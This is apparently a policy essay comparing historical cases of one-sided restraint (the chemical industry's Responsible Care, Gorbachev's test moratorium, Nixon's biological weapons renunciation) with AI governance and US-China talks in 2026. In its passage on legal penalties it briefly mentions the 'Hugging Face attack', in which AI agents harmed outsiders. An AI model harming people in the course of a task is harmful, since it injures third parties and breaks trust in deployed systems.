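In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies had a reason to improve careless ones. In October 1989 their trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme all members had to join. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe.

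Members of the programme gave up little. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and nobody from outside had to check the grades. One of the association's board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used public records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of product, and compared the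 prediction with its actual emissions.

Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members of the programme. From 1990 on, members also improved more slowly than comparable facilities, by 0.045 standard deviations a year. King and Lenox compared how fast companies cut their emissions before and after the programme began. The yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members.

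King and Lenox's study is good evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down. When they compared companies with themselves over time, the gap in relative improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their pollution more honestly. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped by turning the public's attention to non-members.

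The American nuclear power industry did better with a similar body. It had fewer companies, less competition and a government regulator behind it. The body twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from informed outsiders.

By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its codes and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that partly credits his study with improving the programme. If he is right, critics with good data helped bring about improvements that the members' own advocacy had not.

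### The Soviet test moratorium

In July 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, and would not resume after 1 January if the United States stopped too. The moratorium lasted 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, explains why the Reagan administration didn't follow.

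American officials thought Gorbachev's offer of a mutual halt to nuclear testing was propaganda, partly because he wrote to Reagan only a day before telling the world. They also remembered that the Soviet Union had started a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly broken it three years later. Above all, the Americans were still building new weapons, while the Soviets had nearly finished a similar programme. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests", so a mutual halt would leave the United States behind.

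Gorbachev tried to answer the doubts in December 1985 by offering to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the halt. Time reported that the administration suddenly began listening, but Reagan concluded that same month that the country would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. In March 1986 Gorbachev said that the Soviet moratorium would last only until the next American test (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t*). American tests continued, but he still extended the moratorium in May and again in August. A State Department spokesman responded to the August extension by saying that a moratorium was "not in our security interests" (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*).

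Some benefits came later. The two governments held six expert meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 they ran a joint experiment to verify each other's tests. In 1990 they ratified two testing treaties signed in the 1970s. Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, when both sides had largely finished their weapons programmes and relations were much better. This one prompted Congress to pass a one-year halt, which became law in October 1992, and the United States has not resumed testing.

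### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. His advisers thought this a small loss because the weapons were slow and unpredictable, the country had few of them, and it was keeping its nuclear and chemical weapons. Domestic protest over chemical weapons, especially their use in Vietnam, had also made the existing policy awkward.

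The United States began destroying its stocks of biological weapons in 1971 and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility. Soviet negotiators had wanted a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons but later accepted a separate one for biological weapons. In August 1971 the two governments published identical drafts, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature the following April.

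The convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Bidgood and Revill cite interviews suggesting that the Soviet military wouldn't have believed American assurances whatever the Americans did to prove them. If so, Nixon's openness persuaded Soviet diplomats to sign but left the generals unconvinced, and without inspections the treaty couldn't force them to disarm.

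### Which conditions predict success?

The table compares the four cases on seven conditions that could plausibly help an advocate. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

| Condition | CFCs | Responsible Care | Test moratorium | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate can afford it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals have a cheap alternative | Yes, once rules created a market | Yes, they set their own targets | No | Yes, nuclear weapons |
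| Others can verify conduct | Yes | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Defectors face penalties | Yes | No | No | No |
| Allies inside rivals | Some | Some | A few | Among diplomats at most |
| A recent accident or shock | The ozone hole | Bhopal | Chernobyl, during the moratorium | Chemical weapons scandals |
| A government can bind everyone | Yes, through a treaty | Not used | No | No |
| Did rivals change their conduct? | Yes | No sign of it | Not at the time | They signed, then cheated |

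Every advocate could do without what it gave up, so that condition doesn't separate success from failure. In the race models, a longer lead lets a competitor be more careful, but these cases show that restraint can also be less persuasive when a competitor can do without what it gives up. The Soviet Union could stop testing because it had less left to test, and Reagan dismissed the offer for that reason.

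Whether a competitor has a practical alternative to what it is asked to give up helps explain why European chemical companies followed DuPont and why the United States wouldn't stop nuclear testing. It doesn't predict the Soviet Union's behavior on biological weapons, because the Soviets had a huge nuclear arsenal as an alternative and still cheated on the ban.

Verification seems necessary but not sufficient for lasting restraint. Gorbachev's offer of inspectors removed an American objection, but the United States didn't change its position. King and Lenox could measure chemical companies' pollution from public records, but the companies' trade association didn't use such measurements to punish members.

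Accidents are also a poor predictor of strong rules. The Bhopal disaster killed thousands of people and led to Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that had no penalties. The ozone hole had caused no known deaths when it was reported in 1985, yet it led to a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. An accident makes people demand action, but companies can satisfy them with weak measures.

It is hard to judge how much allies inside a rival company help, because the cases include so few of them. The nearest example is McFarland, the only industry member of the expert panel that reported in March 1988. He and Steed recommended that DuPont almost entirely stop making CFCs, and management agreed within a week. Both were DuPont employees, so the example shows how staff can influence their own company, but not whether a competitor can win their support.

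Penalties and a government able to bind everyone are the conditions that best fit the four results. This isn't strong evidence, because the only clear success, CFCs, also met every other condition. The nuclear power industry supports the pattern, but the American and Soviet nuclear arms cuts of 1991 count against it. That September, President George H.W. Bush announced large unilateral cuts to American nuclear forces, and Gorbachev announced matching ones eight days later. No treaty required the cuts to short-range weapons, and nobody faced a penalty for refusing. Both countries had finished building up, both wanted to save money, and Bush had phoned Gorbachev before announcing the cuts on television.

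Competitors may therefore not need penalties when each already wants to stop. Bidgood and Revill conclude that one-sided restraint works better when weapons development has levelled off and both sides have reached a similar stage. That condition explains the different responses to Gorbachev's two test moratoriums better than any factor in the table.

### How far do the conditions hold for AI?

The timing in late 2026 looks much more like that of 1985 than 1991. AI capabilities are advancing faster than they were a year ago, and no leading developer thinks it has finished. A company or state that called for a halt now would be asking its rivals to stop mid-programme.

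The leading developers are only a few months ahead, so they can absorb delays of weeks, but a year's delay would be much harder. They can replace some careless practices with closer monitoring fairly easily, but nobody has an easy alternative to the next, more capable model. DuPont could sell its existing customers a more expensive replacement chemical, whereas an AI company that slows down has only its older models to sell.

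DuPont's example suggests that governments can make use of companies that stand to gain from regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for such companies and forming coalitions of "the green and the greedy". If strict testing would help Anthropic against less careful rivals, Anthropic has a reason to keep supporting it when its principles are under pressure. Governments would then have to accept Anthropic's support but set a faster timetable than it asked for, as they did with DuPont.

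Legal penalties are weak. Some states can fine developers for breaking transparency rules, but no American law punishes a company for developing AI too quickly. Companies may have to pay for harm they cause, but usually only after it happens. The policy writer Aditya Sinha argues in The New Indian Express that pressure from angry customers won't make up for weak penalties, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack harmed outsiders, not OpenAI's customers.

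The White House accord resembles the chemical industry's original Responsible Care program in that it sets no standard for how safe a company's models must be and has no penalties. Its signatories also include a company with as poor a safety record as xAI. Using external auditors is better than letting companies grade themselves, but only if someone acts on what the auditors find. If the accord works as Responsible Care did, it should make little difference to its weakest signatories until it has penalties.

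The biggest advantage AI safety advocates have over advocates in the earlier cases is allies inside rival organisations. The employees who signed July's open letter work for competing developers, which can't easily replace them. But there is no comparable sign of support inside Chinese laboratories, where it would matter most for a pact with China.

A recent accident, the Hugging Face attack, has also made it easier to argue for caution, but its effect may not last. The Montreal Protocol followed the discovery of the ozone hole by about two years, and Responsible Care followed Bhopal by nearly five. Two years is a long time in AI, and the public may lose interest sooner because nobody was hurt in the attack.

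The US government could bind every American developer but has chosen not to. Sinha says the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company stopped a proposal for an industry self-regulator with three phone calls to Trump in August. They reportedly argued that it would entrench the three leading laboratories. In September, Musk endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, so support for a slower pace didn't mean support for a body that might enforce one.

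### China and the United States as advocates

No government can bind both American and Chinese developers, so the United States and China would have to agree. Each has asked for some form of common rules.

China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before it joined the Bletchley summit. In it, China called for safe AI that stays under human control, but also for every country to have an equal right to develop AI, and objected to attempts to hold other countries back. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. It passed by consensus but isn't binding. A year later China published an action plan and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which it offered to host in Shanghai. These proposals are mainly about access and cooperation, and none would limit the pace of development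 or let foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory.

American officials can easily read China's AI initiative as a laggard asking for help to catch up, much as Reagan's officials read the Soviet test moratorium. Chinese state media read Amodei's plan as a leader's attempt to stay ahead. Tong Zhao, a contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, suggests a better way to respond to China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. He would ask Beijing questions whose answers determine whether the promise is credible. American negotiators could take the same approach to AI by asking which Chinese models the initiative applies to, who tests them, and what happens if a test goes badly.

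The US and China now have a forum where they can make requests of each other about AI. Chinese and American teams discussed AI alongside trade in September 2026 (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also plan a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

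On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them when they met in Shenzhen later that month (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). This agenda is modest and leaves out the pace of development, but it suits two rivals that don't trust each other. It also lets them discuss proposals in private before announcing them, which Gorbachev barely did in 1985.

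The obstacle is how bad each side thinks losing would be. Sinha quotes Bessent, one of the officials responsible for the dialogue, as saying of a Chinese lead in AI that "nothing else would matter". In the race models, this would be close to maximum enmity. Players in the simulated races often signed agreements and then cheated, and negotiators with views like Bessent's have strong reason to expect cheating too.

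### Why the pace of AI is hard to observe

AI differs most from the earlier cases in how little of it outsiders can see. CFCs stay in the air so long that in the early 1970s the scientist James Lovelock could show that nearly all those ever released were still there. Fewer than half a dozen major companies made them, and the industry had a reliable system for reporting production. Underground nuclear tests shake the ground, but the 1963 test ban left them out because, as Sinha points out, other countries couldn't detect them reliably.

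Outside observers can learn much less from a data centre. Sinha writes that one training a successor model looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Satellites and electricity bills can reveal roughly how much computing power a company has, but not how the company uses it or how much it learns. Suppose an agreement froze every laboratory's computing power while better methods halved the amount needed for a given result each year. After three years, a laboratory that complied fully could achieve results that would have required eight times as many chips at the start.

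This is a problem for the international part of Amodei's plan. According to Sinha, that part has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. Amodei models a speed limit on self-improving AI on the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped American and Soviet missile launchers. Satellites could count launchers, but there is no agreed unit for the speed of self-improvement. Even the lowest level might not hold. Both governments would probably be willing to sign a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly violated it.

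People inside a company can see far more than outsiders, which let METR estimate Anthropic's pace. But Sinha objects that embedded evaluators work at the invitation of the company they examine, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator. David Sacks also complains that METR shares backers and staff with Anthropic. If an American official doubts METR's independence, a Chinese official has even less reason to trust an evaluator's report that an American laboratory has slowed down.

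The United States and the Soviet Union handled a version of this problem with nuclear tests by letting each other's scientists take measurements. American and Chinese evaluators could start by visiting an ordinary data centre in each country that neither government minds revealing. They could try to work out from each centre's records whether it had trained a large model, then check their answers against what it had actually been used for. This would show which methods work before either government had to rely on them. The joint nuclear experiment took place three years after Reagan invited Soviet experts to Nevada in July 1985, so the American and Chinese governments would need to begin well before they were ready to agree on a speed limit for AI development.
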